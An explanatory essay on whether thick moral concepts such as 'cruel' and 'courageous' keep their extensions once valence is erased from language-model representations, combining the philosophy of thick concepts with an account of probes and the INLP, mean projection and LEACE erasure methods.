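# Erasing valence from neural network representations to test whether thick concepts keep their extensions

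## Thick concepts, valence and the idea of the experiment

A thick concept, such as *cruel*, *courageous* or *rude*, both describes and evaluates. A thin concept, such as *good*, *bad* or *wrong*, evaluates with little or no description. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued about how description and evaluation are related in thick concepts, and in particular about whether the description alone could distinguish cruel acts from all others. A researcher might be able to test this with a language model by removing the information about good and bad from the vectors that the model computes for descriptions of acts, then checking whether a classifier can still tell the cruel acts from the rest.

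### Thick concepts and their extensions

A person who calls an act wrong says almost nothing about what happened, which could have been a theft, a lie or a broken promise. The word "cruel" is more specific, because it implies that somebody suffered and that whoever did it either wanted that or didn't care. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Max calls Jane courageous, which both evaluates her positively and describes her as willing to face risk. The evaluation alone is not enough to apply such a word correctly. Many bad acts are not selfish, for instance, because a selfish act must also involve an agent who gives themselves priority over others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains.

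The label "thick" comes from Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, though R. M. Hare had drawn a similar line in 1952 between "primarily" and "secondarily" evaluative words. For Williams, thick concepts guide action, since they typically give someone a reason to do or avoid something. The world also guides their use, since whether an act was cruel depends on what happened. The class has unclear boundaries. *Honest* might be partly evaluative or purely descriptive, so it is better to start an experiment with clear cases such as *cruel* and *courageous*.

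The extension of a concept is the set of actual and possible things to which it correctly applies, so the extension of *cruel* includes acts that nobody has yet committed. Two concepts can share an extension without sharing a meaning. For example, *water* and *H2O* plausibly cover the same stuff, although neither concept contains the other. The philosophical question is whether some purely descriptive concept likewise has the same extension as *cruel*. Anyone who had that concept could tell which new acts were cruel without considering whether they were bad. John McDowell's disentangling argument is an influential case that no such concept exists.

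### Valence as a stand-in for evaluation

Researchers need labels for evaluation before they can erase it from a set of vectors, and they usually have labels for valence. Valence is how positively or negatively something is evaluated, as measured by labels or ratings. According to *Levels of Valence* (Shuman, Sander and Scherer, 2013), the psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term for the forces that draw people towards desirable objects and drive them away from undesirable ones. Psychologists now also apply it to emotions, words and events. A typical rating scale runs from 1, extremely unpleasant, to 9, extremely pleasant.

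A word can have unpleasant associations without expressing disapproval, though. An empty glass can disappoint, but someone who calls a glass empty is not criticising it. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) call such words value-associated and show that a standard sentiment dictionary cannot separate them from evaluative words. On the dictionary's scale from –1 to +1, "sunny" and "honest" both score +0.76, and "moldy" and "rude" both score –0.71. People do use the two kinds of word differently. "Truly honest" sounds more natural than "truly sunny", and in a study of 45 adjectives, the modifiers "truly" and "really" distinguished the evaluative adjectives from the value-associated ones, although the two groups had fairly similar average sentiment scores.

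The same gap appears with descriptions of events, which are closer to what the experiment needs. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation* (Shirai and Watanabe, 2024), 1,555 people in Japan rated short episodes for pleasantness and for the morality of the main character. The two ratings correlated at 0.96 across 389 episodes, but 300 of those episodes described moral or immoral conduct by design. Another 30 described bad events that did not involve dealings with other people. Participants rated these as unpleasant, with a mean of 3.43 out of 9, but rated the character's morality at 4.99, almost exactly the middle of the scale. So one rating can stand in well for the other when the episodes describe good deeds and misdeeds, but not when they also include plain bad luck.

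One difficulty is that "positive" covers several things. Shuman and colleagues distinguish pleasantness, usefulness for one's goals, power, fit with one's self-image, and moral goodness. These can conflict, as when a dessert is pleasant but bad for a diet. A rescue from a burning house is frightening and admirable, and a rater who has to give it a single number must somehow combine the two. Rohr and Wentura (2022), in *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition*, also separate affective valence, which belongs to an emotional response, from semantic valence, which is stored knowledge that something is good or bad. The experiment needs only semantic valence, since it concerns information in text about whether an event is good or bad, and it does not assume that a language model feels anything.

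Valence misses some of evaluation, at least for words. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) compares thick words in English, Dutch and Italian with descriptive words of similar valence, using free association and fill-in-the-blank tasks, among others. The results for the two groups of words still differed. An eraser that removed everything valence ratings measure might therefore leave in place some of what makes *cruel* evaluative.

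### From a sentence to a direction

A language model processes the sentence "The guard kicked the prisoner's crutches away and laughed" as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the representation, or hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers, and each vector contains 2,048 numbers. Averaging the token vectors at a given layer is a common way to represent the whole sentence as a single point in 2,048-dimensional space.

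A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property off such points. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the sentence's vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The probe classifies the sentence as "cruel" if the score is above zero and "not cruel" otherwise. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples until the probe classifies most of them correctly. The weights w form a vector in the same space as x, so they define a direction. Moving a point along this direction raises its score, while moving it at right angles leaves the score unchanged. When researchers say that a model represents cruelty "as a direction", they mean that position along some such line separates cruel acts from others. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but it does not show whether the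 model uses it.

Probes of this kind work on moral content. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes at each layer, one for each category of a theory of moral psychology (such as care and harm, or fairness and cheating). The training data were pairs of a moral sentence and a matched neutral one. The six directions were distinct but partly aligned. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the shared part might reflect general emotional charge rather than morality, since no control ruled that out. The same doubt applies to any probe for *cruel*, which may have learned little more than "something bad happened".

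Valence has directions too. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) derives one without sentiment labels and uses it to sort positive from negative sentences in film reviews. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, position along this one line gave an AUC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. (AUC is the chance that a random positive sentence gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

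Erasing a property means editing the vectors so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer predict the property from them, while keeping other information. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) defines the task in roughly this way. If the class is all linear classifiers, erasure succeeds when none of them predicts the property better than a guess that ignores the vector. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for an edit that achieves this.

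### The five steps

For *cruel*, the experiment would run as follows.

1. Collect short descriptions of acts, some cruel and some not, that avoid the word "cruel" and its close relatives.
2. Label each description twice, once for valence and once for whether the act is cruel.
3. Run the descriptions through a language model, take the vectors from a chosen layer, and erase valence from them.
4. Train a fresh probe to predict valence from the edited vectors, to see how much of it is left.
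5. Train another probe to predict cruelty from the edited vectors, and compare its accuracy on new descriptions with the accuracy before erasure and with guessing.

Steps 4 and 5 follow the usual way of evaluating an eraser. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), one test set consists of biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. After erasing gender, the researchers train one classifier to recover it, which measures leakage, and another to predict profession, which measures how much useful information has survived. In the thick-concept version, valence replaces gender and cruelty replaces profession. The analogy is imperfect because a nurse can be of any gender, whereas it is hard to find a cruel act that people rate positively, and on some philosophical views there could not be one.

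Step 4 is needed even though a single direction can capture sentiment well. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing one direction eliminated 76% of models' above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews without task-specific training. But that figure measures only the models' own answers. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) also trains a new probe on the edited vectors. In the model Qwen3-4B, removing a valence direction and retraining the probe lowered its AUC on film-review sentences only from 0.909 to 0.907, so nearly all the sentiment information remained, spread over other directions. Testing a thick concept at that point would have meant testing it with valence almost intact.

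The experiment's individual methods are established. Probes can detect moral categories in representations, and *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applies LEACE to sentiment about food, service, noise and ambiance in restaurant reviews. But no published study appears to have run all five steps on a thick concept such as *cruel* or *courageous*.

The closest work is *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). They gave 14 models pairs of short phrases that differed by a moral standard or by another standard, such as etiquette or prudence, and looked for the components that change the model's verdict. The attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) they found contributed as much to verdicts on rude remarks and risky shortcuts as to verdicts on theft. When the prompt did not contain the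 word "morally", the heads contributed just as much to verdicts on phrases where something good or bad merely happened to a person. This is some evidence that there is a single evaluative signal to erase, but it also suggests that the signal is not only about conduct.

Liga and colleagues also removed information, but they edited the category and measured the verdict, the reverse of what the thick-concept experiment would do. In eight models, they removed or swapped the direction that encoded the kind of standard at stake. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2 to 11%.

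### Survival and collapse

Step 5 has two clear outcomes: survival, where a classifier can still pick out the cruel acts after valence is erased, and collapse, where it no longer can. Partial losses of accuracy fall between them.

If a classifier can still tell cruel acts from others after valence is erased, the naive conclusion is that *cruel* must have a descriptive counterpart with the same extension, because the classifier had no access to good and bad. If it no longer can, the naive conclusion is that, without evaluation, cruel acts have nothing in common for a classifier to find.

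Both readings need qualification. A classifier that still works after erasure might be relying on valence that the eraser missed, or on evaluation that the valence labels never captured. A classifier that fails might do so because almost every cruel act in the collection had a negative label, so the eraser removed information about suffering and malice along with valence. The classifier is also given only a few hundred or a few thousand descriptions, whereas a concept's extension includes every possible act to which it applies. The vectors for those descriptions come from a model trained on text by people who were evaluating acts as they wrote about them.

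## What theories of thick concepts predict

Philosophers developed theories of thick concepts to explain what words such as "cruel" mean, and those theories don't cover classifiers. We can derive a prediction from one by assuming that the model's vectors contain all the descriptive (non-evaluative) facts that bear on whether an act is cruel, and that the eraser removes all information about good and bad but nothing else. We can then ask whether the remaining information would still distinguish cruel acts from others.

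The main dispute is over separabilism, the view that a thick concept consists of a descriptive part and an evaluative part, which analysis can separate. Some separabilists predict that a thick concept will keep its extension when valence is erased, and some of their opponents predict that it won't, but there are views on each side that predict the opposite.

### A description with an attitude added

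On the simplest separabilist view, to call an act cruel is to say that it has certain descriptive properties and is bad for having them. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, attribute analyses of this kind to Charles Stevenson, R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn. Their clearest example is the slur "Kraut", which applies to all and only Germans and adds contempt for them. Someone who feels no contempt can still tell exactly whom a bigot would call by that name.

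Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the analysis for "tactful", with T standing for some set of descriptive properties:

An act is tactful if and only if it is T and it is good because it is T.

The second condition requires that an act be good because it is T. By Hare's principle of universalizability, anyone who judges one act good for this reason must, to be consistent, judge every other T act good as well. Once a speaker has made the first judgement, the second condition therefore excludes no T acts, and evaluation has no further influence over which acts the speaker calls tactful.

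Hare also thought that speakers could isolate the descriptive concept by cancelling the evaluation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can say "chaste" in a certain tone of voice, or put it in scare quotes, to pick out the same people without praising them. Hare's view therefore predicts that thick concepts keep their extensions when valence is erased. The classifier should do as well as before, because the erased attitude never helped to sort the acts.

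Blackburn argued in 1992 that an attitude can affect which things a word covers even if it is not part of the word's meaning. For example, people who say "fat" with a sneer might not use the sneering word for Pavarotti, because they admire him too much in other ways. But according to Blomberg's *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (2007), Blackburn thinks that "cruel" and "courageous" have a unifying descriptive feature, whereas "funny" and "gross" do not. He expects most thick concepts to have one because it makes them easier to teach and learn. So he would predict that *cruel* and *courageous* keep their extensions when valence is erased, and could accept that *funny* does not.

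### The outsider

The best-known argument against the two-component view, the disentangling argument, comes from McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". McDowell's target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about how things are. Blomberg reconstructs the argument from four premises, which in plain terms are:

1. People apply at least some moral concepts genuinely, which means that they follow a consistent standard and are not just venting feelings.
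2. If non-cognitivism is true, anyone who applies a concept genuinely is responding to a kind of thing that exists in the world whatever people happen to value.
3. If a concept picks out such a kind, an outsider who ignores the community's values could in principle learn its extension.
4. For at least one of the genuine moral concepts, no outsider could do this, even in principle.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that at least one genuine moral concept does not pick out a value-free kind. By premise 2, non-cognitivists must then say that people do not apply this concept genuinely, which contradicts premise 1. So non-cognitivism is false.

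McDowell supports premise 4 with a thought experiment. An outsider watches a community that has a word for some virtue. The outsider can see which acts people apply the word to, and all the descriptive features of those acts, but does not try to understand why people admire them. McDowell doubts that this outsider could always predict how the community would apply the word to new cases. The difficulty comes from not trying to understand the admiration, and McDowell allows that the outsider need not share it.

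Williams used the same idea against two-component analyses of thick concepts. If such an analysis were correct, a second concept could pick out the same acts without evaluating them, but Williams saw no reason to expect that such a concept would always be available. He also described a more sympathetic observer, who does not share people's values but can anticipate how they will use a concept, though only by grasping its evaluative point in imagination. Blomberg objects that nobody has explained clearly how grasping the point in this way differs from accepting it.

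Before erasure, a language model is roughly like Williams's observer. Its vectors contain information about what people praise and condemn, whether or not the model values anything itself. Erasing valence puts the classifier in the position of McDowell's outsider, who has only the descriptive features and a record of how people have applied the word. If McDowell is right, the classifier may fit the examples it was trained on but will make mistakes on new ones. However, his argument requires only one thick concept that an outsider could not learn, and that concept might not be *cruel*.

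Hare replied in 1997 that a person who cares nothing for kindness could still recognise the qualities that other people call kind, and could predict that they would also call a newcomer with very similar qualities kind. Blomberg points out that this assumes the qualities are purely descriptive, which is the point in dispute. The two sides are left with opposing intuitions about what an outsider could do. Blomberg puts the burden of proof on Hare, who has to defend a claim about every thick concept, while McDowell needs only one exception.

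Non-cognitivists can disagree with Hare. Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, for example, reject premise 2. Blackburn thinks moral consistency requires only that people are troubled when they react differently to two cases and can't find a relevant difference between them. The acts they condemn don't all have to belong to one descriptive kind. A non-cognitivist who holds this view can accept that the outsider would fail, and so can accept collapse.

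### Shapelessness

McDowell argues that the outsider fails because there is no descriptive pattern to find. A concept has a descriptive shape if all the things in its extension, and only those things, are similar in some way that people can state and understand in non-evaluative terms. The shapelessness thesis is that evaluative concepts have no such shape. Cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, but that similarity is evaluative.

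Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes two versions of the thesis. On the weaker version, the meaning of "cruel" does not include a descriptive pattern. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists, not even one that people could discover only by investigation. Only the stronger version predicts collapse, because a classifier learns from examples and could pick up a pattern outside the word's meaning.

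#### Why supervenience does not settle the matter

Most philosophers accept that the evaluative supervenes on the descriptive, meaning that two acts cannot differ in evaluation unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. This may seem to guarantee a descriptive pattern, but it does not. If D(x) is the complete description of an act x, supervenience implies that there is some function f for which

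cruel(x) = f(D(x)),

where f gives the answer "yes" or "no" for every complete description. But f could be any function at all. Suppose someone tossed a coin once for each possible description and wrote down the result as the answer. Acts with identical descriptions would always get the same answer, so supervenience would hold, yet the "yes" acts would have nothing in common. McDowell makes the same point about lists. However many cruel acts we list in descriptive terms, there may be no descriptive way of grouping exactly those acts together.

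One could join the descriptions of all cruel acts with "or" and call the result a descriptive concept. But a list of past cases doesn't show how to classify a new one, and a complete list would have to include every possible cruel act. Roberts notes that defenders of shapelessness must deny that such a disjunction is a property.

She also shows that they need D(x) to cover a great deal. On their view, two acts could be alike in themselves but differ in their circumstances, so that one is tactful and the other is not. To guarantee the same verdict, the description might have to include the whole world in which the act takes place. A one-sentence description includes very little of that, so if shapelessness is true, some of the sentences in the experiment may not contain enough information to settle whether the act was cruel, even before erasure.

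#### The evidence for it

The case for shapelessness rests mostly on examples. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes, observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a painful spinal tap is not. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, considers a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing might be kinder. New facts can keep reversing the verdict, and there may be no limit to how many matter. Someone who has learned that acts with features a, b and c are kind will misjudge an act that also has a feature x that makes it cruel.

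These examples show that a short list of features is not enough, but they do not rule out a more general pattern. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the varied acts people call kind may all benefit others while treating them as ends in themselves, and that "benefit" might just mean an increase in happiness. Roberts accepts that there is no decisive argument for or against shapelessness. Kirchin rejects separabilism but concludes that shapelessness does not refute it.

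#### What its defenders must accept

Roberts argues that philosophers who think some thick concepts are irreducibly thick must also accept holism and particularism. Holism is the view that a feature that makes one act tactful may be irrelevant in another case, or may even make the act tactless. Interrupting someone, for example, is usually rude, but it can be tactful if it stops them from making an embarrassing mistake. Particularism is the view that there are no true and useful general principles about what makes an act tactful, so people have to evaluate each case.

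This view still allows a rough description of tactful acts. Roberts accepts that they may generally involve concern for other people's feelings, although she thinks there could be exceptions. The view therefore predicts that a classifier will fail some tests after erasure, but not all. It might easily distinguish tactful remarks from weather reports, since only the remarks involve anyone's feelings, but it should fail to distinguish tactful remarks from tactless ones on the same subject.

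#### Väyrynen's objections

Väyrynen argues that the examples reveal nothing special about evaluation. We may be unable to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain, yet *painful* is not an evaluative concept. Biologists also classify some anatomical structures by their role in development, which can stay the same when the underlying genes or cells change. So an outsider might fail to learn *cruel* simply because nobody can express its pattern in other words.

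Väyrynen also leaves open the possibility that the meaning of "cruel" is not evaluative at all. Cruel acts would then share a non-evaluative similarity, even if people could describe it only with the word "cruel". In that case, the extension of "cruel" should survive erasure, because an eraser that removed only evaluation would leave the similarity intact.

His other objection is that the standard for applying a thick concept can change with context. An old redwood is far older than an old bumblebee, and standing up to school bullies likewise takes courage by a different standard than saving a civilisation. Within a single context, many thick concepts may still have a descriptive shape. Suppose that "selfish" applies to acts that favour the agent's own happiness over a greater gain in happiness for others. Once the context determines how much greater the gain must be, the selfish acts are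 those that pass the threshold. A classifier should be able to learn this without information about good and bad, as long as the examples share a standard. If the examples mix several standards, it may make mistakes that are unrelated to erasure.

### Separable concepts with an evaluation inside

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can determine the extension of an important thick concept without making some evaluations, but they deny that this refutes separabilism. In their view, McDowell and Williams considered only analyses in which the descriptive part settles the whole extension. Elstein and Hurka propose two other patterns of analysis.

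In one pattern, the description only narrows the range of properties that could matter. Roughly, a distribution is just if it is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution. The meaning of "just" does not specify those properties. Egalitarians think the relevant property is equality, while others think it is giving people what they deserve. They can disagree about whether a particular distribution is just and still use the same concept.

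Jonathan Dancy objected to a similar proposal by Gibbard. He argued that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some term, so the descriptive part could always stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka reply that it could, but that it would be a different concept with a different extension. If we take the evaluation out of "distributively just", what remains covers all distributions, including the unjust ones. This suggests that after erasure the classifier could still tell distributions from other things, but could no longer tell which distributions are just.

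Virtues need the other pattern, in which an evaluation appears inside the description. Elstein and Hurka analyse a typical courageous act in roughly this way:

- the act is good;
- the agent accepts harm, or a risk of harm, in order to achieve something whose goodness outweighs the badness of that harm;
- any act with this feature is good because of it.

They compare the Spartan soldiers at Thermopylae with someone who refuses a robber's demand for "a nickel or your life". Both accept a risk of death, but for goals of very different value. Preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than the soldiers' lives, so the Spartans were courageous. Keeping a nickel is not worth dying for, so the person who refuses the robber is foolhardy. Without information about what is good or bad, a classifier might still recognise that both were taking a risk, but it could not weigh the risk against the goal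 and so could not tell courage from foolhardiness.

Elstein and Hurka's analysis of cruelty responds to two examples from Hilary Putnam. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. To exclude the surgeons, Elstein and Hurka add a descriptive condition, that a cruel person wants the suffering or is indifferent to it. To include the second case, they replace "pain" with "evil". Cruelty then means causing something bad out of a desire for it or indifference to it, so people need to know what is bad for someone before they can tell which acts are cruel.

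So separabilists can predict collapse, but on this theory only if the eraser removes information about the value of goals and harms as well as acts. The evaluation inside *courageous* concerns the agent's goal, not the act. If researchers label only acts as good or bad, the eraser might remove the information that the Spartans' stand was good but leave the information that Greek civilisation was worth preserving. A classifier could then combine the value of the goal with the size of the risk and still recognise courage.

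The classifier could also succeed without the evaluation, by finding the descriptive features that make goals worth pursuing. Elstein and Hurka accept universalizability, so they think that some property always settles what belongs in the extension, even though the word's meaning does not specify it. Roberts notes that on this kind of analysis an outsider could learn the concept, but is very unlikely to.

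Stephen Burton's analysis, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, rules this out. Burton holds that a courageous act is good because of a particular instance of holding firm despite great personal risk. Other instances may not be good, and no descriptive rule picks out the ones that are. The analysis is still separabilist because it contains only a description and a thin evaluation, but it predicts collapse even for a classifier that could find every descriptive pattern.

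Conversely, a philosopher could consistently hold that *chaste* has no separate parts and that some descriptive concept happens to have the same extension. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this combination uncharacteristic of people who reject separabilism. It predicts that *chaste* would keep its extension after valence is erased, because the classifier could use the descriptive concept instead.

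### Evaluation that is itself thick

The predictions so far assume that to evaluate something is to judge it good or bad. Kirchin rejects this. He argues that thick concepts are as evaluative as *good* and *bad*, but more specific. In his view, a person who calls something grotesque or macabre has evaluated it, even if they are neither praising nor criticising it. The same thick concept can also count in favour of something on one occasion and against it on another. The danger of a cliff path is usually a reason to avoid it, but for some walkers it is a reason to go. A thick concept's range of uses must include positive and negative verdicts, but a particular use need not express either.

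Dancy also treats thick concepts as evaluative in their own right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks their practical relevance makes them evaluative. To explain why water matters to someone lost in a desert, we have to mention other facts, such as the person's thirst, but we don't need such an explanation for why courage matters to what people do. To be competent with the concept of courage, a person must be able to work out both which acts are courageous and what difference courage makes in the circumstances.

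If Kirchin and Dancy are right, the classifier should still recognise cruel acts after valence is erased. The eraser removes information about whether an act is good or bad, but leaves the more specific evaluation of it as cruel. The classifier would not need a descriptive counterpart of "cruel" to recognise these acts, whereas on Hare's view it would.

Roberts combines this idea with shapelessness. On the position she sets out, tactful acts have an evaluative shape but no descriptive one, and that evaluative shape is not a matter of being good or bad. This position predicts that a classifier can still identify tactful acts after an eraser removes only valence, but not after an eraser removes all evaluation. The second eraser would have to remove tactfulness itself, however, so the classifier's failure would be guaranteed.

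The table sets out the main predictions. Separable and inseparable views appear under both outcomes.

| View | Separable? | Prediction when valence is erased | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare's two-component view | Yes | Survival | A descriptive concept has the same extension, and the added attitude does not affect it. |
| Elstein and Hurka's analyses | Yes | Collapse, if the eraser also removes the value of goals and harms and the classifier finds no descriptive substitute | A thin evaluation helps to fix the extension. |
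| Burton's analysis | Yes | Collapse | Only some instances of the description are good, and no descriptive rule picks them out. |
| McDowell's and Williams's view | No | Collapse for at least one thick concept, on new cases | The acts share an evaluative pattern but no descriptive one. |
| An inseparable concept with a descriptive counterpart | No | Survival | A descriptive concept happens to have the same extension. |
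| Kirchin's and Dancy's thick evaluation | No | Survival | Removing good and bad leaves the more specific evaluation in place. |

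## How INLP and LEACE remove information

The predictions above assume an eraser that removes all information about good and bad and nothing else, which no existing eraser does. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) are designed only to stop linear classifiers from predicting a label. Both delete directions from the space of vectors, but they use different rules to select them, which affects how much other information is lost.

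### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced INLP in *Null It Out*, mainly to remove information about gender and race from text representations. Applied to valence, it would work as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict valence from the vectors.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors x for which w · x = 0.
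3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common label.

With two classes, the classifier has a single list of weights w, and the projection is

Px = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w.

The fraction measures how far x extends along w, and the formula subtracts that component from x. This makes w · Px = 0 for every x, so the old classifier gives every act the same score.

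One round is usually not enough, because a new classifier can often find another direction that predicts the label. Suppose each act's vector has only two numbers. Two good acts are at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and two bad acts are at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second number minus the first is 1 for the good acts and −1 for the bad ones, so a classifier with weights w = (−1, 1) separates them perfectly. Projecting out this direction moves the good acts to (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the bad acts to (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). All four are now on one line, but the good acts are still further along it on average, and a new classifier can get three of the four right. INLP therefore runs a second round, which removes the only remaining direction and puts all four acts at (0, 0), erasing all other information along with the valence.

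Real vectors have far more dimensions to spare, but removing information from them can take many rounds of INLP. In one test, Ravfogel and colleagues used word vectors from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. A linear classifier could at first distinguish male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, although a nonlinear classifier could still recover much of the information. Removing 10 directions learned by INLP lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing 10 directions chosen by people, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%. So the vectors also encoded gender in ways people had not thought of, and the same may be true of valence.

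For the biographies labelled with gender and profession, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers in succession on vectors from BERT, a language model from 2018. Each round removes at most one dimension when there are two classes, so 300 rounds could remove up to 300 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

INLP can also handle numerical ratings. Instead of a classifier, researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the rating, then project out its weights.

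### The condition for linear guardedness

INLP trains another classifier to test whether a label is still predictable. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that researchers can instead check a simpler condition by computing averages.

Vectors X linearly guard a label Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

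The theorem is that X linearly guards Z if and only if every class has the same mean vector. This is equivalent to Cov(X, Z) = 0, which means that no number in the vector has any covariance with the label. The equivalence is easy to see with two classes. If Z is 1 for good acts and 0 for bad ones, and p is the share of good acts, then

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ is the mean vector of the good acts and μ₀ that of the bad acts. If both kinds of act occur, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

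The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Take any linear predictor η(x) = w · x + b and any convex loss L. Then

E[L(η(X), Z)] = E[ E[L(η(X), Z) | Z] ]

≥ E[ L(E[η(X) | Z], Z) ] (by Jensen's inequality, within each class)

= E[ L(w · E[X | Z] + b, Z) ] (because η is linear)

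= E[ L(w · E[X] + b, Z) ] (because the class means are equal).

The last line is the loss from guessing w · E[X] + b for every act, so every linear predictor does no better than some constant guess. Intuitively, replacing each act's vector with the mean for its class can't increase a linear predictor's loss, and if the class means are equal, every act gets the same vector.

Equal means are also necessary. If the means differ, the cross-entropy loss of the best constant guess can be lowered by adding a small weight in the direction from the bad mean to the good mean, so the constant guess is not optimal.

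The theorem explains why one round of INLP left valence behind in the example. Write δ = μ₁ − μ₀ for the difference between the means. After a projection along w, the difference that remains is

δ − ((w · δ) / (w · w)) w,

which is zero only if w points in the same direction as δ or directly opposite. In the example, δ is (0, 2) but the classifier's weights were (−1, 1). Those weights were good for prediction, since subtracting the first number cancelled variation that had nothing to do with valence. But the best direction for predicting a label is often not the direction that an eraser needs to delete.

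One limit of the guarantee, even for linear classifiers, is that it covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a linear predictor gives three good acts the scores 1, 1 and −2, and three bad acts −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, yet a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that AUC can also differ from 0.5 when the means are equal, but that ordinary training would not find such a predictor. A linear probe that reaches the optimum of a strictly convex loss gives every example the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

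Second, researchers have to estimate the means from a sample, and the guarantee holds only for that sample, so the means may still differ on other acts after erasure. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe must fail on the data used to fit LEACE, so its failure there is no evidence about leakage on new data. To check how much valence is left, researchers need acts they did not use to fit the eraser.

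### Mean projection

Since the means differ by δ, the simplest remedy is to project out δ itself:

r(x) = x − ((δ · x) / (δ · δ)) δ.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. Ravfogel and colleagues had mostly used support vector machines, classifiers whose weights depend mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues argue that an eraser should depend on all the examples, as a mean does. When they repeated the experiments on gender in word vectors, a single mean projection achieved linear guarding, while INLP needed 10 to 15 projections.

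After INLP removed gender from the word vectors, the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Mean projection left it at 0.373. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement as INLP when they followed mean projection with projections along random directions. The improvement therefore came from deleting many directions and had little to do with gender.

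A few extreme vectors can distort mean projection by pulling a class mean away from most of its members. LEACE relies on means and covariances, so a few very unusual descriptions could distort it too.

### The LEACE formula

Many linear edits make the class means equal. Of these, LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance between the old and new vectors. Its formula is

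r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

The matrix W whitens the vectors, and its pseudoinverse, W⁺, reverses the whitening. Q is an orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening.

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean vector, then rescale the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. **Project.** Pick out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with valence. With two classes, this part lies along a single direction.
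3. **Unwhiten.** Convert that part back to the original scale and subtract it from x.

With two classes, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − ((c · (x − E[X])) / (c · δ)) δ, where c = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE and mean projection both move vectors along δ, the difference between the means, but by different amounts. Mean projection uses how far a vector extends along δ. LEACE uses the best linear predictor, a least-squares regression, to estimate how much valence the vector contains, then removes that amount along δ. The direction c gives the regression's weights, up to a scale factor. In the four-act example, c has the same direction as the first classifier's weights, (−1, 1).

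The table applies each method to the four acts, which come from an example in *LEACE*.

| Act | Original | INLP, two rounds | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Good | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bad | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bad | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

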